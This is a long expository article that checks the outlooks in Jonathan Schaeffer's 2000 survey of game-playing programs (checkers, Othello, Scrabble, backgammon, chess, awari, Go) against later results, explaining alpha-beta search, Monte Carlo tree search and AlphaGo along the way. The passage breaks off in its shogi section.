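# Jonathan Schaeffer's 2000 survey of game-playing computers and how its outlooks turned out

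## What the survey was and how it judged programs

Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, published "The Games Computers (and People) Play" in 2000 as a chapter in the book series *Advances in Computers*. It surveyed programs that play classic board and card games, fifty years after Claude Shannon's paper on programming a computer to play chess. Schaeffer counted game playing among the major successes of artificial intelligence. Programs played better than the best people at checkers, Othello and Scrabble, and about as well at backgammon and chess. They were still weaker at bridge, poker and Go, the East Asian game in which two players surround territory with stones on a 19-by-19 grid.

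The chapter marked forty years since Arthur Samuel wrote about computer games in volume 1 of the same series. Samuel's checkers program was the first to have notable success against people. The editor, Marvin Zelkowitz, suggested that Schaeffer review the decades since Samuel's article. Schaeffer's own publication list, the University of Alberta's *AI Publications 2000*, puts the chapter in volume 50, but the bibliography dblp, in *Advances in Computers, Volume 52*, lists it in volume 52.

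Schaeffer also published a one-page abstract under the survey's title, *The Games Computers (and People) Play* (2000), in the proceedings of AAAI-00, that year's conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001), an article in the September 2001 issue of *AI Magazine*, is shorter than the survey and reprints portions of it. Quotations from Schaeffer below come from this article.

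Schaeffer also competed in the field he surveyed. He was the principal author of Chinook, a checkers program he wrote with four colleagues. In 1994 it became the first program to win a human world championship in any game. He also worked on a poker program, Poki, which he rated a strong intermediate player "at best".

### Three classes of game

The 2001 article sorts the main games by how programs compared with people. In checkers, Othello and Scrabble, computers were better than every human player. In backgammon and chess, they were competitive with the world champion. Schaeffer described both groups as "in some sense" the past, because few researchers were still trying to build stronger programs for them. Bridge, Go and poker were the subjects of current research. He explained that the search method that had worked for chess was hard to apply to these games, either because each position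 offers too many moves or because the players cannot see all the facts.

Solving a game means establishing by computation what happens when both sides play perfectly, which is a stronger achievement than playing better than every human. Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, separates three grades of solution, using terms from Victor Allis's 1994 thesis. A game is ultra-weakly solved when it has been proved who wins but no winning strategy is known, weakly solved when there is also a strategy from the starting position, and strongly solved when there is one from every legal position. For example, in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, a short mathematical argument proves that the first player wins on a board of any size but doesn't show which moves to make. The solved games on Schaeffer's list in 2001 were comparatively small, such as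 Connect-4 and Nine Men's Morris, and the list included none of the eight games he treated at length.

### What counted as evidence

Schaeffer relied above all on matches against champions, and he thanked the champions who had accepted them for making it possible to measure progress scientifically. He also used ratings. When Chinook retired in 1997, it was rated 200 points above the highest-rated human, on the same scale that chess players use. A player rated *d* points higher on that scale can expect to score about 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the points in a match, which is 0.76 for a 200-point lead. Schaeffer gives it as 75 percent. He also considered tournament records, such as that of Logistello, the leading Othello program of the 1990s, which won 18 of the 25 tournaments it entered. Finally, he used analyses in which experts searched finished games for mistakes.

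Analysis of the moves could overturn the conclusion suggested by a match result. In 1979 Hans Berliner's backgammon program BKG9.8 beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one, winning four of the five games. Berliner then checked the play and found that the program had missed the best move in eight of the 73 positions where it had a real choice, while Villa had made the technically correct play almost every time. He concluded that Villa had played better. The score is weak evidence against that conclusion, because if each game were a fair coin toss, a given player would win at least four out of five about 19 percent of the time.

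The public had even less evidence for its view of Samuel's program. After the program won a single game against Robert Nealey in the early 1960s, many people concluded that checkers was no longer a challenge for computers. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, a page on the Chinook project's website, describes the excitement over a machine that had beaten a "master". It also quotes Nealey's lavish praise of the program's endgame, but rejects most of it.

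The early Othello programs best illustrate Schaeffer's concern, because the researchers themselves overestimated them. In Othello, players take turns placing two-coloured discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over the opposing discs they trap. Paul Rosenbloom's Iago, from the early 1980s, dominated the other programs of its day, but it played only two games against world-class human players and lost both. The claim that it was of championship standard rested on its ability to predict 59 percent of the moves that human experts chose. This is a poor measure of strength, because a player can agree with the experts on most moves and still lose the game on one of the others.

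By the end of the decade, Bill, a program by Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan, had overtaken Iago, winning every test game between them. Bill also won one game against Brian Rose, then the highest-rated American player. Lee and Mahajan judged Bill "one of the best, if not the best" Othello players in the world. Schaeffer commented that "there is danger in extrapolating conclusions based on limited evidence".

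A later experiment partly supports him. Before Logistello's 1997 match with the world champion, Michael Buro, who wrote the program, had it play Bill in five-minute games. Bill looked eight to nine plies ahead, a ply being one move by one player. It was about as strong as a Logistello restricted to three plies, which Buro called mediocre by the human standards of 1997. He offered two explanations: people had become much better at Othello in the meantime, and researchers had overrated the early programs. The experiment can't distinguish between them, so Bill may have deserved more of its 1990 reputation than the result suggests.

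Schaeffer did not require a fixed minimum number of games. He called the 1997 victory of Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, over the champion Garry Kasparov a "single, nonrepeatable data point", partly because six games were too few. Yet he took Logistello's match that year, also six games, as confirmation that computers were ahead. It was reasonable to treat the matches differently. Logistello won all six games and had years of tournament results behind it. If draws are ignored, a program equal to its opponent would win all six one time in 64. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three.

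### How a program chooses a move

Most of the board-game programs that Schaeffer credited with success combine an evaluation function with alpha-beta search. An evaluation function is a formula or network that scores a position without playing it out. For decades it was usually a weighted sum of features that are easy to count. A toy version for checkers might give one point for each extra piece and a tenth of a point for each extra legal move, so a side with one more piece and two fewer moves scores 0.8. Alpha-beta search looks ahead before applying the function, which makes up for some of the errors in its estimates.

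Suppose a program can play A, B or C, and its opponent has three replies to each. The evaluation function scores the position after each reply, and higher scores are better for the program. The opponent will pick the reply with the lowest score, so each move is worth only the lowest score among its replies.

| Program's move | Scores after the three replies | Worth of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 8 | 3 |
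| B | 2, skipped, skipped | at most 2 |
| C | 6, 4, 7 | 4 |

The search starts with A, which guarantees 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so the opponent can hold B to 2 or less whatever the other two replies score. That is worse than A, so the search drops B without scoring those replies. C guarantees 4, and the program plays C. It has scored seven positions instead of nine and made the same choice a full search would have made.

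The saving depends on the order in which the search examines moves. If it had started with C and looked at the opponent's strongest reply first each time, it would have needed only five positions, all three under C and one each under A and B. In general, if every position offers *b* moves (the branching factor) and the search goes *d* plies deep, a full search scores *b*^*d* positions. Alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 when *d* is even. Schaeffer puts the branching factor for chess at roughly 40. With that figure, a four-ply search scores 2,560,000 positions in full, or 3,199 using alpha-beta with perfect ordering. He reports that most strong programs came within a small constant factor of the best case.

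Good move ordering helped search do well by roughly doubling the depth that a given computer can reach. Search ran into trouble because the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth, and it grows faster in games with more moves per position. Shogi, or Japanese chess, has 80 to 120 moves in an average position. Amazons, a recently invented game in which each move also blocks a square of the board, can have several thousand in its opening phase, and its best programs typically searched five plies ahead.

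### Sampling, learning and hidden information

Schaeffer picked out two newer techniques as likely to matter more in the near future. One of them, Monte Carlo simulation, judges a move by sampling many possible continuations and averaging the results. It suits games in which chance or unseen cards create too many cases to check them all. A Scrabble program, for instance, can deal the opponent a random rack from the tiles it has not yet seen, play a few moves, note the difference in points, and repeat. Maven, the leading Scrabble program, typically ran 1,000 such simulations, each three plies long, before choosing a move. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many simulations.

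Temporal-difference learning is a way to set the weights in an evaluation function, and Schaeffer calls it a direct descendant of Samuel's work. It adjusts the function so that its score for a position moves towards its later scores in the same game. In the simplest form the rule is

new *V*(now) = *V*(now) + *α* [*V*(next) − *V*(now)]

where *V* is the score and *α* is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If a position scores 0.40, the next one scores 0.60 and *α* is 0.1, the first score moves up to 0.42. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of *V*(next), and over many games that information works its way back to earlier positions. No human expert has to label anything, so a program can learn from games against itself.

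Hidden information means facts that affect the game but a player cannot see, such as an opponent's cards. Backgammon has chance but no hidden information, since players cannot predict the dice but both see the whole board. A poker player must choose one action without knowing which of many situations is the real one. The table above would no longer be enough, since the program could not determine which position it was in. Predictability also becomes a weakness. Müller notes that perfect play in such games generally requires mixing moves at random, as in rock-paper-scissors.

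### The outlooks

Schaeffer gave dates for few of his predictions. The table gives his outlook for each game, or his judgment of the current state where he made no forecast, in words from the 2001 article. It includes five games he covered only briefly. Awari is an African game of sowing and capturing stones, and in Lines of Action each player tries to bring all their pieces together.

| Game | Schaeffer's words | Time span |
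|---|---|---|
| Checkers | "might be possible to determine the game-theoretic value" | none |
| Othello | gap over people "large and effectively unsurmountable" | none |
| Scrabble | after one improvement, "nearly perfect" | none |
| Backgammon | "on par with the best players in the world" | none |
| Chess | "doubtful that this experiment will ever be repeated" (of Deep Blue's match) | none |
| Bridge | "well on the way to becoming a world-class bridge player" | none |
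| Poker | "a considerable gap remains to be overcome" | none |
| Go | "many decades of research and development" to championship level | **many decades** |
| Shogi | championship level "still a few decades away" | **a few decades** |
| Awari | a perfect player "will soon be available" | **soon** |
| Lines of Action | gap over people "large and growing" | none |
| Hex | "competitive with strong human players" on smaller boards | none |
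| Amazons | "not yet competitive with strong human players" | none |

Other researchers of the time named a year in their predictions. Jaap van den Herik, Jos Uiterwijk and Jack van Rijswijck reviewed the field in "Games solved: Now and in the future" (2002). According to *Solved Games (I)*, Scheuring's 2010 seminar presentation on that paper, they expected checkers to be solved by 2010 and Scrabble programs to be nearly perfect. Hsu (2018) reproduces a longer list of predictions for 2010 in *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*, a set of lecture slides that cites the same paper. Hsu dates the list to 2000 but does not name its source.

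| Level predicted for 2010 | Games |
|---|---|
| Solved | awari, Othello, checkers |
| Better than the best human | chess, draughts on a 10-by-10 board, Scrabble, backgammon, Lines of Action |
| Equal to the best human | Go on a 9-by-9 board, Chinese chess, Hex, Amazons |
| Grandmaster, able to beat most people | bridge, shogi |
| Amateur | Go on the full 19-by-19 board |

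## Five games in which computers were already ahead or level

### Checkers

Schaeffer's evidence on checkers came mostly from contests between his own program, Chinook, and Marion Tinsley, a retired mathematics professor. Propp's eyewitness account of their second match, *Chinook*, puts Tinsley's record at nine losses in more than a thousand tournament games over forty years. Chinook qualified to challenge him for the world title in 1990, but the checkers federations refused to sanction the match and created a separate World Man-Machine Championship. Tinsley won the first contest for it in 1992, by four games to two with 33 draws. In the 1994 rematch, after six draws, Tinsley resigned the match and the title because of his health, so Chinook became champion without ever winning a match against him. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following week, and he died eight months later.

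Its 200-point rating lead is stronger evidence that it was better than everyone else. Under the rating formula, a player with that lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^−0.5), or about 76 percent. A draw counts as half a point, so over 40 games the stronger side would expect about 30 points, for example from 21 wins and 19 draws.

Chinook's real matches were much closer than that. In 1995 it defended the title against Don Lafferty, the second-best human player, with one win and 31 draws. That is 52 percent of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 11 rating points by the same formula. Expert games of checkers usually end in draws, so the 200-point figure probably exaggerates how often Chinook would have beaten the best people. Chinook was still ahead of them, as it did not lose a game after 1994.

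Schaeffer singled out Chinook's endgame databases as its notable feature. The team built them backwards from the end of the game, a method called retrograde analysis. They worked out the result of every position with one piece on the board, then every position with two, and so on. A capture always leads to a position with fewer pieces, whose result they already had. By the time of the survey, the databases covered all 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces. When alpha-beta search reached one of these, it could use the true result instead of an estimate. Chinook looked at least 19 plies ahead against Tinsley, so its search occasionally reached a database position on the first move of a game.

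In many games, Chinook could use its databases to prove a draw before either side had made ten moves. Schaeffer suggested that if a draw could be proved that early, it might also be possible to prove one from the starting position, which would solve checkers.

### The proof that checkers is a draw

In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) confirmed the hint that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They had set the problem aside in 1996 as too hard for the computers of the day. When they returned to it in 2001, they recomputed in one month databases that had originally taken seven years. By 2005 their databases covered every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. The computation ended in late April 2007, according to the news report *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007).

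Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but the proof needed only a small fraction of them. To show that Black, who moves first, can get at least a draw, the team had to find one opening move that holds against every White reply. They used the move written as 09-13 and examined all seven replies. To show that Black can't do better, they needed only one White reply to each of Black's other six opening moves, as long as it prevented a win. At every later turn, too, the proof had to cover all the attacker's moves but only one adequate reply from the defender.

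One program managed the growing tree of positions and chose which to examine next. It used proof-number search, which estimates how many more positions must be settled to prove a given one and works first on those that need the fewest. It passed each chosen position to Chinook, which ran an alpha-beta search for about 15 seconds. If that proved nothing, a second solver worked on the position for about 100 seconds. Checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces come off the board quickly, and lines of play soon reached positions in the ten-piece databases.

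The team's program also began by provisionally counting as a win any position that Chinook scored as heavily favourable. It finished the proof on that assumption, then raised the threshold and repeated the process until no assumed wins were left. This gave the team an outline of the proof early on, and they spent the rest of the time filling it in. They estimated that the whole forward search covered about 10^14 positions, and that a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search without databases would have needed about 10^21.

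The result is a weak solution. The program can't lose from the starting position, but if its opponent blunders, the proof may not contain the winning reply. Schaeffer had written only that a solution "might be possible", and he completed one six years later. The forecasts that checkers would be solved by 2010 were also right, since it was solved three years before then.

### Othello

Logistello owed much of its strength to an evaluation function whose weights came from data. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) describes the function, which is based on small groups of squares, such as an edge, a diagonal or a three-by-three corner. Each square is empty, black or white, so an eight-square edge has 3^8 = 6,561 possible arrangements and a corner has 3^9 = 19,683. Logistello stored a number for each arrangement and scored a position by adding up the numbers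 for the arrangements on the board. It kept separate tables for 13 stages of the game, with about 1.2 million numbers in total.

Buro found these numbers by linear regression on several million positions from games the program had played against itself, each labelled with its true or estimated final result. He chose the table entries that minimized the squared errors. This improved on his previous method by as much as searching two plies deeper, or using a computer about ten times as fast, would have.

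In August 1997 the Othello program Logistello won all six games of a match against the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, by an average of 44 discs to 20. It ran on an ordinary PC and examined 160,000 positions a second, less than a thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. Programs played the endgame perfectly. Buro, who wrote Logistello, thought people were at a particular disadvantage in Othello because one move can turn over many discs, which makes looking ahead very hard, especially near the end.

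Schaeffer's verdict that the gap between computers and humans at Othello was "effectively unsurmountable" has held. In 2001 he made no forecast about solving the game. Six years later he and his checkers colleagues named it as the next popular game likely to be solved, though they warned that this would take considerably more computing. The list of predictions for 2010 included Othello being solved by then, which was 13 years too early.

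Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that perfect play leads to a draw, as expert players had expected. The board starts with 60 empty squares. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 different positions with 50 empty squares and used the existing Othello program Edax to estimate the value of each. He then selected 2,587 that would be enough to prove the draw if the estimates were right. He broke these down into positions with 36 empty squares, about 1.5 billion in total, and used a modified Edax to search those to the end of the game. All 2,587 estimates turned out to be correct. Errors in them could have lengthened the search without making the proof false, because the estimates were used only to choose which positions to search.

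Edax examined 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or about a billion for each of the 1.5 billion problems. At the speed Takizawa gives, a single 3-gigahertz processor core would have taken roughly 1,300 years. This is also a weak solution, and Takizawa did not guarantee that the software would exploit a blunder. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) sets a stricter standard that requires a program to also find the best reply after any mistake by its opponent. Takizawa has met that standard for Othello on a 6-by-6 board.

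### Scrabble

A Scrabble player has more than 700 legal moves on average, and can have over 5,000 when holding two blank tiles. Running 1,000 simulations on each move would have taken Maven too long, so it first narrowed the list. Maven's author, Brian Sheppard, gave it several move generators that each proposed up to ten moves. One looked for moves that scored well and left useful letters on the rack, while another looked for ways to stop the opponent from playing all seven tiles, which earns a 50-point bonus. This left 20 to 30 candidates to simulate. Once the bag held nine or fewer tiles, Maven switched to specialised searches that took advantage of how little was still unknown.

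Simulation may not have been the main reason for its success. Sheppard told Schaeffer that always taking the score-and-rack generator's first choice was enough to play "championship-caliber Scrabble", and called the rest "massive overkill".

In 1997 Maven lost both games of a match against Adam Logan, one of the best players in North America. In March 1998 it beat a team of the world champion, Joel Sherman, and the runner-up, Matt Graham, by six games to three. That July it beat Logan by nine games to five. In the twelfth game Logan led by 98 points with only a few moves left, but Maven played MOUTHPART for 100 points and won by 440 to 438.

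These scores are weaker evidence than they look. If Maven and its opponents were equally strong, Maven would still win at least 15 of 23 games about 10 percent of the time. Including the two losses from 1997 raises that to 21 percent. The analysis of mistakes is more persuasive. In the second Logan match, Maven lost an average of nine points a game through errors, while Logan lost 40. Most of Maven's errors came from programming faults, since corrected, and from missed chances to exchange a few tiles. Schaeffer calculated that if Sheppard added such exchanges, Maven would lose less than one point a game, which is why he called its future play "nearly perfect".

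Later results fit Schaeffer's view that people had fallen behind computers at Scrabble, although the margins in matches stayed small. In 2006 Quackle, another program that relies on simulation, beat the former world champion David Boys by three games to two. Schaeffer and his colleagues included Maven in a 2007 list of programs with superhuman strength.

### Backgammon

TD-Gammon, written by Gerald Tesauro at IBM, learned its evaluation function by playing against itself. The function was a neural network, a formula with adjustable weights arranged in layers. It took in about 300 numbers describing the board, combined them in 160 intermediate units, and returned an estimate of how many points the player could expect to win. Tesauro set its roughly 50,000 weights by temporal-difference learning over some 1.5 million games. The program scored each of the 20 or so ways to play its dice roll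 and chose the best.

Tesauro (1994), in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, reports that a network given only the raw position reached a strong intermediate level. TD-Gammon came close to the best human players only after he added hand-designed features.

In 1998 TD-Gammon played 100 games over three days against the world champion, Malcolm Davis, and lost by eight points. Backgammon players can offer to double the stakes during a game, and some wins count double or triple, so a single game can decide a long match. In game 16 the program wrongly raised the stakes to eight and, according to the encyclopedia article *TD Gammon*, went on to lose 32 points. It must therefore have been 24 points ahead over the other 99 games.

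Leaving out a player's worst game improves anyone's record, so this doesn't show that TD-Gammon was really the winner. Because of the dice, the total is weak evidence in either direction. Suppose the result of one game has a standard deviation of three points, which is plausible when players can double the stakes. The total over 100 games then has a standard deviation of 3 × √100 = 30 points, so a margin of eight could easily be luck. If one player were truly better by a tenth of a point per game, that advantage would take about 3,600 games to reach two standard deviations.

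Davis and Tesauro both went through the moves afterwards and came to similar conclusions. Tesauro wrote that the program might have shown "a superhuman level of performance", apart from one terrible doubling decision. Schaeffer was slightly more cautious, rating it on par with the best players and "possibly, even better". That caution was reasonable in 2001. Experts now use neural-network programs such as GNU Backgammon and eXtreme Gammon as the standard for judging their own play, and they count any move that the program rates below its first choice as an error.

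### Chess

Deep Blue's strength came from speed. IBM's engineers built a chip that could generate moves, search and evaluate positions by itself, at more than two million positions a second. The machine had 30 processors, each able to use 16 of these chips. Alpha-beta search is hard to divide among many processors, so the machine reached 200 million positions a second rather than its theoretical peak of about a billion. Kasparov beat an earlier version by 4–2 in 1996 and lost to Deep Blue by 3.5–2.5 in 1997.

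Schaeffer called this a tremendous achievement but doubted that it settled who was better. It was an exhibition match of six games, while world championship matches had lasted between 16 and 48. IBM had since retired the machine, so nobody could collect more data. His doubt was justified, because only three of the six games had a winner, and between equal players a given side will win at least two out of three exactly half the time. Buro wrote in 2000 that many people still regarded Kasparov as the better player. The match result and the quality of the games did show that a computer could compete at that level.

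Schaeffer thought it "doubtful that this experiment will ever be repeated". He was right about Deep Blue, which never played again, but other programs on much cheaper hardware soon took its place.

| Year | Human player | Program | Score, human first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| 1997 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2.5–3.5 |
| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
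| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

The three tied matches suggest that Schaeffer was right to call chess level rather than lost to computers. In 2006 Kramnik, the reigning world champion, drew four games against Deep Fritz and lost two, one of them by overlooking a checkmate on the next move. By Schaeffer's standard this was a small sample, since an equal opponent would win both decisive games one time in four. Even so, in *Checkers Is Solved* the following year, he and his colleagues counted Deep Fritz among the superhuman programs.

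No reigning champion has played a comparable match since, and the programs have kept improving. In 2025 Stockfish, a free program that combines alpha-beta search with a neural-network evaluation function, had a rating of around 3,600 on the lists that rank chess programs. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the programs earn their ratings against each other, but the gap is too wide for this to change which side is stronger. Chess remains unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of positions at 10^40 to 10^50, and Takizawa thought that a solution might require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

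### Awari

In awari each side has six pits, the game starts with 48 stones, and a player wins by capturing more than half of them. Researchers had built databases for all positions with up to 38 stones, so Schaeffer expected a perfect player "soon".

In September 2002, two years after the survey and a year after Schaeffer's article, Romein and Bal announced in *Awari is Solved* (2002) that the game is a draw. The Register (2002) reported the result on 11 September. Romein and Bal published the full technical paper, *Solving the Game of Awari using Parallel Retrograde Analysis*, in 2003.

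Others had tried searching forward from the start to reach databases of positions with up to 40 stones, an approach that later worked for checkers, but lines of play did not reach the databases quickly enough. Romein and Bal instead used retrograde analysis on all 889 billion positions in the game, which took 51 hours on 144 processors. The result was a strong solution, which neither checkers nor full-size Othello has.

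Romein and Bal also used the database to check how well the leading programs of 2000 had played. Schaeffer had written that there was little doubt such programs were much stronger than any person, but they were still far from perfect. At that year's Computer Olympiad, Marvin chose a best move 82 percent of the time and its opponent, Softwari, 87 percent. Romein and Bal estimated that either program would lose to the database by about 27 stones to 21. Although Marvin was less accurate than Softwari, it won the tournament 4.5 to 3.5, and it won the deciding game despite making 13 wrong moves.

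## Go and shogi, expected to hold out for decades

Schaeffer's longest forecasts were for Go and shogi. He wrote in the 2001 article that it would take "many decades of research and development" to produce Go programs of world-championship calibre, and that championship-level shogi was "still a few decades away". He cited Martin Müller, who wrote the Go program Explorer, for the Go outlook and the shogi researchers Iida, Sakuta and Rollason for the shogi outlook. By the end of May 2017, programs had beaten the top-ranked Go player and a reigning shogi champion.

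### The case for "many decades"

The best Go programs of 2001 were weak even by amateur standards. Amateurs start with kyu ranks, which count down to 1 kyu as a player improves, then rise through the dan ranks from 1 dan. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Human vs. Computer Go*, equate each step with roughly one handicap stone, which the weaker player places before the game begins. Programmers claimed ranks as high as 3 kyu, but Schaeffer reported that most experts put the programs at about 8 kyu. On that estimate, a 1-dan amateur could have given the best program eight stones and still had an even game.

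One obstacle was Go's branching factor of about 250. The table gives the number of positions a four-ply search has to score. For shogi it uses a branching factor of 100, the middle of Schaeffer's range.

| Four-ply search | Chess (40) | Shogi (100) | Go (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 2,560,000 | 100,000,000 | 3,906,250,000 |
| Alpha-beta, perfect ordering | 3,199 | 19,999 | 124,999 |

A full four-ply search is about 1,500 times larger in Go than in chess, but with perfect move ordering the ratio falls to 39. The Go search would then cover 124,999 positions, which Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, could have examined in under a thousandth of a second. Real programs never order moves perfectly, and four plies is very little in a game of about 350 moves, but faster computers would still have let a Go program search somewhat deeper.

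Search depth was of little use without an evaluation function to score the positions at the end of the search. A chess program gets a fair estimate by adding up the pieces. In Go all the stones are alike, and what matters is which groups the opponent will eventually capture, which may not become clear until much later. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, call this a bigger problem than the number of moves. Strong players couldn't supply a formula either. David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion who has made public forecasts about computer games since 1968, explains in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that experts often prefer a position because its stones have "better shape", which they can't quantify for a programmer.

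Programmers therefore wrote the knowledge into their programs by hand. David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, identified more than 50 major components that a strong program needed, and Schaeffer compared them to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. This is the best argument for Schaeffer's forecast, because if every component has to be good, improving one achieves little, and a faster computer doesn't repair the others.

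Tournament rules and unpublished methods slowed progress further. The rules limited each program to a single processor and 30 minutes a game. A game could last 180 moves a side, which left ten seconds a move. Müller complained in 1999 that few top programmers wanted to publish their methods, so others could learn the most interesting ones only by asking.

### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 researchers successfully applied a method to Go that needs no evaluation function. Monte Carlo tree search judges a position by playing it out to the end with random moves, many times over, and counting the wins. This works because a finished game of Go is easy to score, even though an unfinished one is not. The program keeps a tree of the positions it has examined. Schaeffer and colleagues describe four steps, which it repeats until time runs out:

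1. **Descent.** Starting from the current position, follow promising moves down the tree to a position at its edge.
2. **Simulation.** From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. **Update.** Add the win or loss to the record of every position on the path back to the start, and forget the random moves.
4. **Expansion.** Add one new position to the tree.

The descent needs a rule that balances moves with good results against moves that the program has hardly tried. A common one chooses the move with the highest value of

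*w*/*n* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

where the move has won *w* of its *n* simulations, *N* is the number of simulations for all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. Move A has won 60 out of 80 and move B 12 out of 20. A scores 0.75 + 0.24 = 0.99 and B scores 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08, so the next simulation goes to B. If B then loses three times in a row, its score drops below A's and the search returns to A.

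When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins, which may not be the one with the highest win rate. Schaeffer and his co-authors compare a move that won 7 simulations out of 10 with one that won 65,000 out of 100,000. The standard error is about 14 percentage points for the first move's 70 percent win rate and 0.15 for the second's 65 percent, so the second move is the safer choice.

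The method also eased the problem of the branching factor, because the tree grows deep along promising lines and hardly at all elsewhere. But random players overlook obvious captures, so a program can lose many simulations from a good position. Researchers biased the random moves towards sensible replies, such as rescuing a stone from immediate capture, and added small libraries of three-by-three patterns. They also learned more from each simulation by giving a bonus to every point where the program had placed a stone in a simulated game it won.

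On 22 August 2009 Fuego, an open-source program from Schaeffer's university, beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, on the 9-by-9 board. Schaeffer and colleagues call it the first time a program beat a world-class Go player without a handicap. This was a single game on a board used by beginners, and Schaeffer had warned against that kind of evidence in 2001. Later results confirmed it, and by 2014 he and his co-authors rated programs as strong as the best professionals on the small board.

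Programs were rated only as strong amateurs on the full board. Lee and colleagues record that the handicap in games between people and programs fell from 29 stones in 1998 to about four in 2012, where it stayed for three years. Zen, the strongest program of that period, could beat a top professional with four stones but not with three. The forecasts for 2010, of amateur strength on the full board and equality with the best people on the small one, were therefore close.

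By then Schaeffer had changed his mind about the full game. According to an author note in the online version of the 2014 article, IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, he now found it plausible that a computer would soon beat Go's grand masters. "Ten years ago, I thought that wouldn't happen in my lifetime," he said. Progress on the full board was slow when he changed his view, but he was proved right within two years.

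### AlphaGo

AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes how AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks. The policy network picked out a few good moves in a position, so the search could ignore most of the 250 possible ones. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, which gave Go programmers the evaluation function they had lacked.

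DeepMind trained the networks in stages. The policy network first learned to predict human players' moves, using 30 million positions from 160,000 games between people. A copy of it then played against itself and learned to favour moves that led to wins. Finally, the value network learned to predict game results from 30 million self-play positions. Lee and colleagues note that the copy was used only to produce these positions. In matches, AlphaGo used the original policy network, which imitated people.

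A network that DeepMind released in December 2014 predicted 55 percent of experts' moves, slightly less than the 59 percent on which Iago's claim to championship standard at Othello was based. AlphaGo, however, used such predictions only to decide where to search. In its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, it made a move that its engineers thought a person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing (Dean 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). The search chose the move despite that low probability, and AlphaGo won the game.

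AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. But Fan was not among the top 300 players. Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1, but lost 4–1 in March 2016.

By Schaeffer's standards, that match did not settle who was better, just as four wins out of five had not settled it in the 1979 backgammon match. A rating list that Lee and colleagues cite put AlphaGo second in the world, 65 points above Lee Sedol and 34 below Ke Jie of China. A 65-point lead means an expected score of only 59 percent. The evidence became much stronger in 2017, when an improved version won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals and then, in May, beat Ke Jie 3–0.

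That October, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. A single network provided both the move probabilities and the estimated chance of winning. The program played against itself, using tree search to choose each move. It then adjusted the network's probabilities towards the share of the search each move had received, and its estimate towards the game's result. Search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network could improve by imitating the search. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

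### What Schaeffer had foreseen

In 2001 Schaeffer identified Monte Carlo simulation and temporal-difference learning as techniques with a growing role in game-playing programs. AlphaGo later used methods related to both, but he had not connected either with Go. He recommended simulation for games with chance or hidden information, neither of which Go has. The simulations he described, such as Maven's in Scrabble, compared a short list of moves without building a search tree.

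Schaeffer was closer to right about learning from self-play. AlphaGo Zero improved its own evaluation function by playing itself, as TD-Gammon had done in backgammon, though unlike TD-Gammon it trained its estimates only on final results. He did not foresee the deep convolutional network, which detects small local patterns and combines them, layer by layer, into larger ones. Such networks could learn from examples the knowledge that experts had been unable to put into words.

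Levy made a similar mistake. He had correctly predicted that a chess program would first win a match against a reigning world champion in 1997. He expected Go programs to reach world-champion level in "2035 or thereabouts", because he did not see how programmers could make rapid progress if experts couldn't explain their judgments. He admitted in February 2016, after Fan's defeat, that he had been wrong. Ke Jie lost in 2017, 18 years before the date Levy had predicted.

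In his AAAI-00 abstract, Schaeffer also expected games research to become "less visible and more academic". That fairly describes much of the work on Monte Carlo tree search, including Fuego, but not AlphaGo. The match in Seoul drew wide attention from the media and the public and became the subject of a documentary. Most universities also lacked the resources to build such a system. Lee and colleagues estimated that a team with four graphics processors would need about a year to train AlphaGo's networks and more than six years to generate the self-play games.

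### Shogi

Schaeffer considered shogi harder for computers than chess because it has a larger board, 40 pieces instead of 32, and more moves in an average position. Players can also return captured pieces to the board, so the game doesn't simplify as it goes on. Yet programs already played at master level, and some could solve composed checkmate problems more than 1,500 plies long.

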